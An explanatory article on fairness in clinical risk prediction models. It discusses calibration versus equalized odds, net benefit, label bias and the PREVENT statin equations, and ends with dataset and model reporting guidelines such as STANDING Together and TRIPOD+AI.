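# Transparent reporting, participatory design and impact assessment as complements to calibration in clinical AI

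## Risk scores, calibration and health equity

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has, or will have, a particular health outcome. It may be a short equation that a doctor can run on a web page or a machine-learning system inside a hospital's record software. Clinicians and health systems use the estimates to decide whom to treat, test or call, so errors that fall more heavily on one group of patients can widen existing differences in health. Much technical work on fairness has therefore gone into calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, for every patient group. Many researchers and regulators hold that calibration should be combined with open documentation of the model, a say for the people it affects, and an assessment of what happens to patients when clinicians act on the score.

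### From patient record to prescription

The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023, estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years and, for younger adults, the next thirty. The basic version uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and any drugs the patient already takes for blood pressure or cholesterol, all from the health record (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*). A fuller version adds a measure of blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and a deprivation index for the patient's zip code, but neither version uses race.

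Clinicians need a rule to turn the predicted percentage into a treatment decision. The usual rule is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which they offer the intervention. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the 2026 American guideline uses PREVENT's estimate of the risk of heart attack and stroke. As Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more. From 3% to just under 5%, treatment is reasonable after the clinician and patient have discussed it. Below 3%, the advice is mostly about diet, exercise and other habits, with exceptions for some people who have high cholesterol or a high thirty-year risk.

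Thresholds depend on medical judgements about harm and benefit. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who performs extensive surgery on every patient with a risk of 10% or more accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold for that decision between 5% and 40%. The statin guideline uses 3% because trials showed more benefit than harm at or above that risk, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026).

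Changing the eligibility rule for a treatment can matter as much as changing the risk model. The American College of Cardiology reported in *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) that the new guideline makes nearly 25 million more American adults eligible for statins than the old one. The largest increase was among middle-aged people whose ten-year risk is low but whose thirty-year risk is not, who qualify under the guideline's additional thirty-year criterion.

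A health system may also score its members for likely future need and enrol the highest scorers in a care management programme, in which nurses typically check on patients between visits, sometimes by phone. Capacity often sets the threshold, so a programme with 500 places enrols the 500 highest scorers, whatever the 500th patient's risk.

### Calibration, overall and by group

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, of 1,000 patients given a risk of 10%, about 100 have the outcome. A model can rank patients correctly without being calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the order of patients, and so the usual measure of ranking, unchanged, but surgeons following the threshold would withhold treatment even from women at extremely high risk. ADNEX's actual estimates were also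 too low in their test data, which had 23% more cancers than the model had predicted.

Overall calibration can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk to 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 150 of the women and 50 of the men go on to have the outcome. The overall rate is 200 in 2,000, or 10%, as predicted, but the model has understated the women's risk, which was 15%, and overstated the men's, which was 5%. Subgroup calibration rules this out because it requires predicted risks to match observed rates within each group.

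Au and colleagues applied the PREVENT equations to the records of 542,848 adults at Kaiser Permanente Southern California and divided average predicted risk by observed risk, so a ratio of 1.0 means the two match. For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the basic equation's ratio was 0.84 in White patients, an underestimate, and 1.18 in Asian patients, an overestimate. Results also differed among Asian groups, with a ratio for heart attack and stroke of 1.13 in Filipino patients and 1.49 in Chinese patients. If a ratio of 1.49 held at every level of risk, a Chinese patient with a predicted risk of 5% would have an actual risk of about 3.4%, and would get a firm recommendation when the guideline intends a discussion at that risk.

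In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 361,778 Sutter Health patients in Northern California. Both teams judged the equations good overall. But in the Sutter data, the equations overpredicted heart attack and stroke most for Filipino patients, a group for whom the Kaiser data had shown only mild overprediction. The teams used different measures of calibration and counted events differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, it seems unwise for a hospital to rely on another's calibration results, since calibration describes how a model performs in a particular population.

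Leaving race out of a model can make it less well calibrated for subgroups. In a diabetes screening example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, a model without race and ethnicity would pass over nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they could expect to benefit from a test.

All these checks need a number and an event to compare it with. Predictive tools produce such a number, but generative tools, such as a system that drafts visit notes or answers patients' messages, produce text, which can't be compared with an observed frequency. Their typical faults are invented statements, omissions and bad advice, which need other tests. Researchers can check the percentages a chatbot gives when a clinician asks for them, but this tells them little about the rest of its text. Calibration therefore applies directly only to predictive tools, while documentation, participation and impact assessment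 are relevant to both kinds.

### Error rates and equalized odds

A threshold divides patients into those the model flags and those it does not, and either result can be right or wrong. At its 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 women with a malignant tumour. This gives a true positive rate, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, of 95%. It also flagged 164 of 460 women with a benign tumour, a false positive rate of 36%.

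Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a fairness criterion called equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires a model's true positive and false positive rates to be the same in every group. If a model flags 80 of every 100 sick women and 10 of every 100 healthy women, it must flag the same proportions of sick and healthy men. The criterion is appealing because a sick person's chance of being missed should not depend on their group. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) presents equalized odds as a way to make medical algorithms perform consistently and equitably across demographic groups.

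### Why a calibrated model usually has unequal error rates

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a model can almost never satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, although both seem like properties a fair model should have. The invented example below shows why. The model gives every patient a score of either 20% or 5%, the threshold is 10%, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

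| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored 20% (flagged) | 500, of whom 100 have the outcome | 200, of whom 40 have the outcome |
| Scored 5% (not flagged) | 500, of whom 25 have the outcome | 800, of whom 40 have the outcome |
| How common the outcome is | 12.5% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 100 of 125 = 80% | 40 of 80 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 400 of 875 = 46% | 160 of 920 = 17% |

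A given score means the same thing for every patient here, but error rates differ widely between the groups. Long (2020) explains in *Fairness in machine learning* that calibration measures false alarms as a share of the people who received a given score, while the false positive rate measures them as a share of the people who turn out not to have the condition. Group A has more high-risk patients, so the model flags more of its members and raises more false alarms. Because Group A also has fewer people without the condition, its false positive rate is higher.

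Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into a formula. Let *p* be the proportion of a group with the outcome, and PPV (positive predictive value) the proportion of flagged people who have it. Then:

False positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

For group A, this gives a false positive rate of 0.125/0.875 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.8, or 46%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates *p*, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. Chouldechova adds that a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs at a threshold, because one group's flagged patients may have scores further above it. The group with the higher base rate therefore usually has the higher false positive rate. Long writes that it must, but the rates could coincide at a particular threshold.

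*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives the general proof, using average scores instead of a threshold. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly. A model can satisfy them approximately only when one of those two situations approximately holds. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports a similar conflict even after loosening equalized odds so that only a weighted sum of the error rates has to match across groups.

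Much of this mathematics grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Its makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups, and both claims were accurate.

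The choice looks different in medicine because being flagged often leads to useful care. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues examined a lung cancer model with a 2% risk threshold for a screening scan. Among people who had lung cancer, the model missed 44% of Hispanic patients, 28% of Asian patients, 13% of White patients and 10% of Black patients. To miss about 15% of cancer patients in every group, clinicians would have to lower the threshold to 1.1% for Hispanic patients and raise it to 2.3% for Black patients. Some Hispanic patients would then have scans, and perhaps biopsies, that could be expected to do them more harm than good, while some Black patients would lose worthwhile scans. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) raise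 the related concern that strict equality rules can worsen performance in the groups a model serves well instead of improving it in the others.

Coots and colleagues' argument is persuasive when the threshold marks the point at which benefit exceeds harm, that point is the same for everyone, and anyone above it can have the scan. It is weaker when patients compete for scarce places, and it does not justify a model that predicts poorly for one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* ties the choice between calibration and equal false positive rates to how the score is used. Equal false positive rates matter most when a false positive means someone is detained, whereas a physician who applies one threshold to all patients needs calibration for the score to be usable at all.

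### Disparity, equity and what calibration leaves out

A health disparity is a measured difference in health or care between groups. In the Sutter data, 5.2% of Black patients, 4.5% of White patients and 2.1% of Asian patients had a heart attack, stroke or related event during follow-up. Asian patients were about eight years younger on average than White patients, which explains some of the gap between those two groups. Age cannot explain the higher rate among Black patients, who were three years younger than White patients.

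Health equity is the absence of unfair and avoidable differences, so assessing it requires judging the causes of a difference as well as measuring it. In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 100 White patients with failing kidneys reach the transplant waiting list, but only 20 of every 100 equally ill Black patients do. This gap is a disparity, and it is also inequitable if it exists because a formula overstates Black patients' kidney function and so delays their diagnosis. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues describe such a formula, which American laboratories used until a task force of kidney specialists removed race from it in 2021.

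Wide health disparities can persist even when a risk model is well calibrated. In the Sutter data, an accurate score would correctly give Black patients a higher average risk of heart disease, but it would not by itself address the reasons for that risk or ensure that anyone receives a statin. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue for calibrated models in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, based on a study of statin decisions, but they acknowledge these limits. They write that statistical fairness checks do not by default consider how developers framed the problem, how they collected and measured the data, or what good and harm the intervention does. They call for combining calibration with transparent reporting, participatory design and impact assessment.

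Transparent reporting means openly documenting a model's purpose, data and tested performance. It should catch weaknesses that buyers and users could not otherwise see, such as a lack of testing in the patients the model will score. Participatory design gives patients, communities and front-line staff influence over decisions about the system, which should catch a model that predicts the wrong thing or triggers an action they do not want. Impact assessment estimates who gains and who loses from the model-guided intervention in a given setting, and should catch an accurate score that benefits no one or only some groups. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction (2020)* comes close to requiring impact assessment before the rest, since it recommends auditing a clinical model with fairness metrics only where the auditors can relate those metrics to the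 effects of the intervention.

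## What a calibrated model achieves and what it takes for granted

To relate a model's errors to their effects on patients, an auditor has to put a value on each of the four possible results of a decision. The clinician may treat a patient who would otherwise have had the outcome (a true positive) or one who would not (a false positive), and may leave untreated a patient who goes on to have the outcome (a false negative) or one who does not (a true negative). Decision theorists call these values utilities, and they can cover anything that matters to the patient, including years of life, side effects and the nuisance of a daily pill. Pfohl and colleagues start their case for calibrated models from these four utilities.

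### From four utilities to one threshold

Suppose a patient's risk of the outcome is *p*. Treating has an expected utility of *p* × U(TP) + (1 − *p*) × U(FP), and not treating has one of *p* × U(FN) + (1 − *p*) × U(TN). Treatment is the better choice when

*p* × [U(TP) − U(FN)] > (1 − *p*) × [U(TN) − U(FP)]

The first bracket is the benefit *B* of treating someone who needs it, and the second is the harm *H* of treating someone who doesn't. The two sides balance at a risk of

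*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

which is the optimal decision threshold. In a simulation, Pfohl and colleagues gave a true positive a utility of 0.8, a true negative 0.2 and both kinds of error zero. The benefit is then 0.8, the harm 0.2 and the threshold 20%. The formula also rearranges to *t*/(1 − *t*) = *H*/*B*, so a clinician who adopts a 10% threshold is treating the harm of a needless intervention as one-ninth of the benefit of a needed one. That is where the nine operations on benign tumours for each malignant one came from in the ADNEX example.

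The formula has no term for the patient's group, so if benefit and harm are the same for everyone, the right threshold is too. But the threshold applies to actual risk, and the clinician sees only a score. If the model is miscalibrated for a group, the right cut-off is the score at which that group's actual risk equals *t*. The simulation included one group whose risk the model overestimated and another whose risk it underestimated. An actual risk of 20% corresponded to a score of about 45% in the first group and about 11% in the second. A clinician who used a 20% cut-off for both would have treated patients in the first group once their actual risk reached 4%, but patients in the second only once it reached 36%. When the researchers recalibrated the scores, the best cut-off became 20% for every group.

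### Net benefit

The same utilities give a way to add up the results for a whole population. Compared with treating no one, each true positive adds *B* and each false positive subtracts *H*. Dividing the total by *B* and by the number of patients *n* gives the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.04 is equivalent to finding 40 patients who need treatment in every 1,000 assessed, with no false positives. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, so a model with a negative net benefit does more harm than good at the chosen threshold.

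In the invented example below, a calibrated model scores two groups of 1,000 patients, and clinicians treat everyone with a risk of 10% or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the outcome | 100 | 50 |
| True positives | 70 | 30 |
| False positives | 270 | 180 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 19% |
| Net benefit | 0.07 − 0.27 × 1/9 = 0.04 | 0.03 − 0.18 × 1/9 = 0.01 |

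The model violates equalized odds, since a sick person in group B is less likely to be flagged than a sick person in group A. Suppose the hospital responds by lowering group B's threshold until the model flags 35 of the group's 50 sick people, or 70%. The five extra cases have to come from people with a risk below 10%. If their average risk is 5%, the hospital must treat 100 more people, 95 of them needlessly. Group B's false positive rate rises to 29%, so both error rates now almost match group A's. But group A gains nothing, and group B's net benefit falls from 0.010 to 0.004, because the 10% threshold was already right for both groups.

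Group B's lower net benefit is not in itself a sign of unfairness, because fewer of its members have anything to gain. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.05 in group B and 0.10 in group A. This model achieves 40% of that maximum in group A but only 20% in group B, so group B may well need better predictors. A calibration check would not reveal this, because a model that gave every member of group B a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated for the group yet flag nobody in it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore ask for models that are calibrated and also predict the outcome well in each group.

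Net benefit also simplifies what patients want. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, object that it adds gains and losses linearly, so it can't represent a risk-averse patient who would accept a lot of unnecessary treatment to avoid a small chance of disaster. They prefer a full decision tree with a utility at the end of each branch, which is more realistic but requires estimating many more numbers.

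### A test on statin decisions

The derivation shows that calibration and a well-chosen threshold are enough in theory. In practice, one of the many methods developers have proposed for building fairness into training might still produce better models. Pfohl and colleagues tested several of them on the decision to start a statin.

Their data were American insurance claims from 2007 to 2019 for people with commercial plans or Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public programme for older people. They selected patients aged 40 to 75 who had visited a clinician by the end of 2008, had never taken a statin and had no history of cardiovascular disease. The models estimated each patient's chance of a heart attack, a stroke or fatal coronary heart disease within ten years. Many patients changed insurer, started a statin or died of something else before the ten years were up, so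 the researchers gave extra weight to similar patients whose outcome they knew.

They measured net benefit at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, which marked intermediate and high risk in the guidelines of the time. Since statins are meant to lower risk, they used a version of net benefit based on the events that treatment prevents. They assumed that a statin cuts anyone's ten-year risk by 27.5%, so a risk of 20% falls to 14.5%, and one of 7.5% falls to about 5.4%. The threshold then determines how much harm treatment is assumed to do. If benefit and harm are equal at 7.5%, taking the drug for ten years must be as bad for the patient as about two percentage points of risk. For any given threshold, this version equals ordinary net benefit multiplied by a constant, so it ranks competing models in the same order.

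The baseline was pooled training, in which developers fit one model to all patients and minimise its average error without regard to groups. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

- stratified training, which fits a separate model to each group;
- fairness-penalized training, which adds a penalty when the model's performance in a group differs from its performance overall;
- worst-group training, which repeatedly shifts weight towards whichever group the model currently serves worst.

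They defined groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They separately analyzed patients with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis, all of which affect cardiovascular risk.

Models trained on pooled data usually ranked patients best within every group. Separate models for each group sometimes came close, mainly for the larger groups, which had enough data to support their own model. The penalized and worst-group models typically ranked patients substantially worse and did not improve ranking even for the groups they were meant to help.

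The main comparison used what the researchers call calibrated net benefit, which is the net benefit after moving the score's cut-off to the point where actual risk equals the intended threshold. By this measure, no alternative beat pooled training in any subgroup at either threshold.

When the researchers left the threshold alone, however, stratified training and one form of worst-group training gave slightly more net benefit in some subgroups. The pooled model had overestimated risk somewhat, and the alternatives that did better were better calibrated near the threshold. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that standard training is not enough reason to assume a pooled model is well calibrated. A health system that cannot recalibrate a model could reasonably prefer one of these alternatives, though the gain would be small.

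A second experiment penalized violations of equalized odds, with penalties ranging from slight to severe. Slight penalties did little harm and improved calibration. Severe penalties shrank the differences in error rates between racial and ethnic groups towards zero. But the model achieved this by giving nearly everyone a score close to the average, which overstated the risk of low-risk patients and understated that of high-risk patients. Net benefit fell in every group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, so the researchers could recover much of it by adjusting the cut-offs, but the error rates were then at least as unequal as under pooled training.

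This is good evidence against adding fairness penalties to a statin model, but weaker evidence about anything else. It comes from one database of insured people, one outcome and one drug, and the 27.5% reduction is an assumption that may not hold equally well in every group.

In the United States, the 2026 guideline replaced the older equations with PREVENT, whose thresholds of 3% and 5% the previous section described, and Khan and Eaton put the start of high risk at 10% instead of 20%. These lower thresholds are much less strict than they look. According to Guideline Central, PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations, and a 3% threshold on PREVENT covers a similar number of adults to a 5% threshold on the older equations. Part of the drop therefore corrects for earlier overestimates of risk rather than reflecting a new view of the harms of statins.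 Under the guideline, clinicians should also not apply the score mechanically. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) calls for them to adjust it for factors that the equations leave out and, in selected patients, to check the result with a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries.

### The assumptions behind the result

Pfohl and colleagues state that their analysis assumes records capture outcomes equally well in every group, capacity does not limit treatment, utilities are the same in every group, and the values built into the data and the choice of problem are openly reported and reflect those of affected patients. They do not say which of their three complements (transparent reporting, participatory design and impact assessment) addresses which assumption, but the matches are fairly clear.

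Impact assessment has to examine the assumption about capacity. A care management programme with 500 places can't enrol everyone above the optimal threshold, so some people who would benefit miss out. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, one group will usually lose more than the other, even under a perfectly calibrated model. The assessment has to estimate that loss for the programme in question, for example by calculating each group's net benefit under the capacity limit. It also has to cover the effect of the treatment itself, which the statin study took as fixed.

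Whether utilities are equal across groups is partly a medical question. A single threshold is right for everyone only if treatment at a given risk does the same good and the same harm in every group. The statin guideline already departs from a single threshold. Khan and Eaton note that lipid-lowering drugs have shown benefit even at lower risk in people aged 40 or over with diabetes, moderate or severe kidney disease, or HIV. Trials can measure such differences, but not how much a patient minds taking a pill every day or losing a day's pay to attend a test. Participatory design is meant to supply this information, for instance by asking patients what trade-offs they would accept. Pfohl and colleagues think their method could be extended to use preferences that vary by group or individual, though they did not try it.

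Addressing the assumption about values requires both transparent reporting and patient participation. Developers make value judgements well before anyone sets a threshold, when they choose which outcome to predict, whose records to use and which intervention the score will trigger. Transparent reporting lets outsiders see these choices, but ensuring that patients would have made the same ones requires their participation.

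The remaining assumption is that the records are equally good. Checking it depends mostly on reporting, because a reader needs to know how the developers measured the outcome and in whom. This assumption deserves the most attention of the four, because if it fails, every other check can be misleading.

### Label bias

Models learn from a recorded outcome, or label, which may differ from what actually happened to the patient. Label bias occurs when this error differs between groups. The best-known case comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) credits that study with bringing the issue of fairness in clinical AI to light.

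The model in that study was supposed to predict the future health needs of American patients, but its developers used future healthcare costs as the label. Costs depend on access to care as well as illness. A patient who struggles to see a doctor generates fewer bills than an equally sick patient with better access, and Black patients in the United States have had worse access than White patients. The model therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to White patients' needs. If a health system used such scores to fill a care management programme, a Black patient would have to be sicker than a White patient to get a place. A model of this kind can be perfectly calibrated for cost in both groups, so comparing predicted with actual costs would not reveal the problem.

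Suppose the records miss half of group B's events at every level of risk. Of 100 patients in group B with a score of 10%, the records show that 10 had the outcome, as predicted, but 20 actually did, so a 10% score means a 20% risk. Patients whose actual risk is between 10% and 20% get scores between 5% and 10%, and clinicians following the 10% threshold leave them untreated. The hospital is in effect applying a 20% threshold to group B and a 10% threshold to group A, as though needless treatment were more than twice as harmful for people in group B.

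The earlier table shows 100 events in group A and 50 in group B, and that difference in base rates made unequal error rates acceptable. But if the records miss half of group B's events, the true number is 100 in each group. The two groups would then be equally sick, yet the model flags 340 people in one and 210 in the other. Checking equalized odds more carefully would not have solved the problem, because true and false positive rates are calculated from the same faulty records.

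The statin study could have a problem of this kind. It identified heart attacks and strokes from diagnosis codes in insurance claims, and counted a death as coronary only if it came within a year of a recorded diagnosis of heart disease. It would therefore have missed deaths from undiagnosed heart disease. If some groups have less access to diagnosis, their true risk would be higher than their recorded risk. Heart attacks and strokes usually lead to hospital care, so the error is probably smaller than it is for costs, but nobody can measure it from the claims alone.

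Detecting label bias requires a second measurement that does not depend on access to care. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from a national health survey that asked participants whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also tested their blood. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity. They then compared its scores with a better label, which counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Including race and ethnicity in a model normally helps calibration, but here it could not correct for the faulty label.

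Hospitals rarely have a blood test for everyone, so developers may have to choose a less biased substitute from the data they have. Pfohl and colleagues, following Obermeyer's recommendation, advise finding out how the error arises and then assessing fairness against a label that plausibly avoids it. Developers can also give the model less information. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe work by Zanger-Tishler and others on models that have to predict cost as a stand-in for need. Removing demographics and past spending, and leaving only markers of current health, can help such a model predict need better. Among people who are equally ill, the removed variables mostly reflect access to care, so including them improves predictions of cost but worsens predictions of need.

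All these remedies require someone to suspect that the label is biased. Developers who work only with the data may have no reason to, but a nurse or a patient may know that people in a certain neighbourhood put off going to the doctor. Label bias is therefore a reason for participation as well as for reporting.

### The dispute over fairness constraints

Some people dispute that calibration comes first. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues make perhaps the strongest case for giving it priority, since they regard calibration as a fairness principle in its own right. If a score means the same risk in every group, decisions based on it treat people at similar risk alike. In their diabetes data, equalizing error rates has the same drawback that Coots and colleagues found in lung cancer screening. The typical patient benefits from a diabetes test if their risk is above 1.5%, but to miss the same share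 of cases among White and Asian people, clinicians would have to test White patients from a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only from 2.5%.

This argument assumes that a constraint should be judged by its consequences. Some people hold that certain rules are right whatever the outcome, for example that nobody should be treated differently because of a characteristic they can't change. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this position defensible, and they accept that a model which uses race may encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, which could outweigh the medical gain. They ask supporters of a constraint to acknowledge the harm it does to patients. That seems fair, and for screening it is hard to see what benefit patients would get from equal error rates in return.

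When resources are scarce, the argument is less decisive. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans about an imaginary programme of free rides to court, in which Black residents lived further away and so cost more to transport. Only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular choice split the rides equally between Black and White residents, although 20 more people would be jailed as a result. The poll was small and was not about medicine, but it suggests that many people care about how benefits are distributed as well as the total.

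A more basic objection is that the debate starts too late, after the important decisions about which problem to work on and what to do about the causes of ill health. Pfohl and colleagues largely agree. They say statistical fairness methods, including their own, are limited mainly because these methods ignore how structural racism and economic inequality produce health disparities and how an intervention might counteract them. They describe their paper as a small step. Calibration is still useful, because a clinician deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs an accurate risk estimate, but a health system could apply excellent models to the wrong problems.

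Matos and colleagues raise a version of this concern when they distinguish fairness metrics that compare a model's performance across groups from metrics that compare only its output, such as the share of each group that it flags. Performance metrics, which include calibration, rely on the recorded outcomes being a fair standard, so they tend to preserve any inequalities in the records. Output metrics don't use recorded outcomes, which makes them more suitable when those outcomes are suspect. In the example of groups A and B, comparing flagging rates of 34% and 21% would at least have prompted someone to ask whether group B was really healthier. But no one could answer that question from the rates alone, and even a perfect model fails output metrics if the groups really do differ.

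Matos and colleagues reviewed literature published from 2014 to 2024, screening 820 records and finding 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. Only 19 of the metrics had been developed for healthcare, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. More than half depended on a decision threshold, which researchers may have picked without any clinical reason.

They rate equalized odds "inadvisable", which supports Pfohl and colleagues' conclusion, but they give a different reason, that it merges two kinds of error into one result that is hard to interpret. They are more favourable to reporting the error rates separately. They consider equal calibration across groups desirable in principle, but advise caution with metrics that reduce it to a single number, because some of these treat overestimates and underestimates alike. They recommend a calibration plot for each group, together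 with a measure of how well the model ranks patients. Ben Van Calster and Gary Collins co-wrote both this review and the guidance on performance measures that the previous section drew on for ADNEX, so the two papers are not independent support for the same approach.

Matos and colleagues also question the goal of equality between groups. They suggest instead that every group should get at least a minimum acceptable performance, set with clinical relevance and known health disparities in mind. This would avoid the levelling down that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues fear from strict equality rules, but it leaves open who decides what is acceptable. Matos and colleagues add that a group that initially benefits less from a model may also be the first to suffer when its performance declines over time, so a gap that looks tolerable at launch may not stay tolerable.

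In a recent study, Anderson and colleagues estimated how a fairness correction to UTICalc would affect patients. UTICalc calculates the chance of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. When the risk is 2% or more, it recommends collecting urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version used race as a predictor. A 2022 version dropped race and added the child's history of infections and the length of the fever. The change brought the true positive rates of Black and other children significantly closer together. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter under the new version and 7 lost one.

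The researchers then used a decision tree to estimate the expected utility of following each version, with utilities based on the costs of care. Average utility barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap between Black and other children narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues take this to suggest that fairer predictions need not lead to fairer outcomes. The result is suggestive, but the sample was small and the gap roughly halved, so the study can't rule out a real improvement. The p-value of 0.44 is also surprisingly high given how little the estimated change varied when the researchers resampled their data. Costs are also a poor measure of how distressing a catheter can be for a toddler and their parents.

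The result of a fairness audit depends on details that developers often leave out, whichever metric the auditor uses. In their review, Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely give confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though some groups are so small that an apparent gap may be due to chance. Groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Black women, are smaller still, and most assessments do not examine them. Matos and colleagues also stress that assessing fairness involves more than choosing a metric, and that transparent reporting is fundamental to it.

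## What reports and model labels are meant to contain

Health researchers have drawn up reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a study should disclose, to prevent omissions of this kind. Journals can require researchers to follow them. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists eight guidelines for healthcare AI, including TRIPOD+AI. The wider review behind *AI in Healthcare* found 26, of which 12 apply to a single medical field, and no universal standard. Other documents describe the data a developer starts from and the finished model a hospital buys.

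| Stage | Document | Who writes it | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Datasheet, or documentation that follows the STANDING Together recommendations | The people who assemble the dataset | Model developers, regulators |
| Developing and testing a model | Study report that follows TRIPOD+AI, or TRIPOD-LLM for language models | Researchers | Journal editors, other researchers, buyers |
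| Measuring diagnostic accuracy | Study report that follows STARD-AI | Researchers | Journal editors, regulators, clinicians |
| First use with patients | Study report that follows DECIDE-AI | The team running the evaluation | People deciding whether to hold a trial |
| Clinical trial | Plan that follows SPIRIT-AI, then results that follow CONSORT-AI | Trial investigators | Ethics committees, regulators, clinicians |
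| Purchase and everyday use | Model card or Model Facts label | The developer or the hospital | Buyers and front-line staff |

### Describing the data

The people who assemble a health dataset often can't remove its biases. Hospital records cover only people who went to the hospital. A collection of skin photographs may show mostly fair skin, so models trained on it perform worse on darker skin. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (2026) recommends that dataset makers at least record the data's purpose, recommended use and attributes, so that developers can judge whether the data suit their project.

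The STANDING Together recommendations cover equity in more detail. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them, as Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, describe. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who create datasets, who should, among other things:

- describe the groups in the dataset and highlight any known missing groups, with the reasons;
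- give the proportion of entries recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say";
- state any purposes for which others should avoid using the data;
- report differences between groups in how much data is missing and how accurate the measurements are (some devices, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin);
- point out labels at high risk of bias, including stand-ins for the real outcome, and describe any attempt to reduce the bias.

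If the developers of the care management model had documented in this way that they used healthcare costs as the label, buyers would have known that the choice was risky, but not how large the resulting error was.

The other 11 recommendations are for developers who use the data. These developers should identify in advance the groups for whom the model may work badly or do harm, drawing on published evidence, clinical experts and people with relevant personal experience. They should then report performance for each group, with a measure of uncertainty, and look for unexpected performance gaps in other groups. Naming the groups in advance matters because a developer who chooses them after seeing the results can leave out those for whom the model performs badly.

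The recommendations are voluntary, though a regulator or funder could make them compulsory. Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat missing information about a dataset as a limitation of that dataset. That seems sensible, because otherwise a developer who discloses a problem looks worse than one who never checked.

### Describing the model

TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. It has 27 items, some with several parts, and replaces a 2015 version that barely mentioned fairness.

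Several items concern the data. Researchers should describe any known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, how representative the data are, and whether they prepared the data similarly for each group. They should say why they chose the outcome and whether they assessed it consistently across groups, which could reveal label bias. If assessing the outcome or a predictor requires judgement, as when a radiologist interprets a scan, they should give the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics.

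Under other items, researchers should report the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for "any key subgroups", and describe any recalibration for particular groups. They should also describe any approaches they used to address fairness, explain why they used them, and discuss fairness when they interpret the results.

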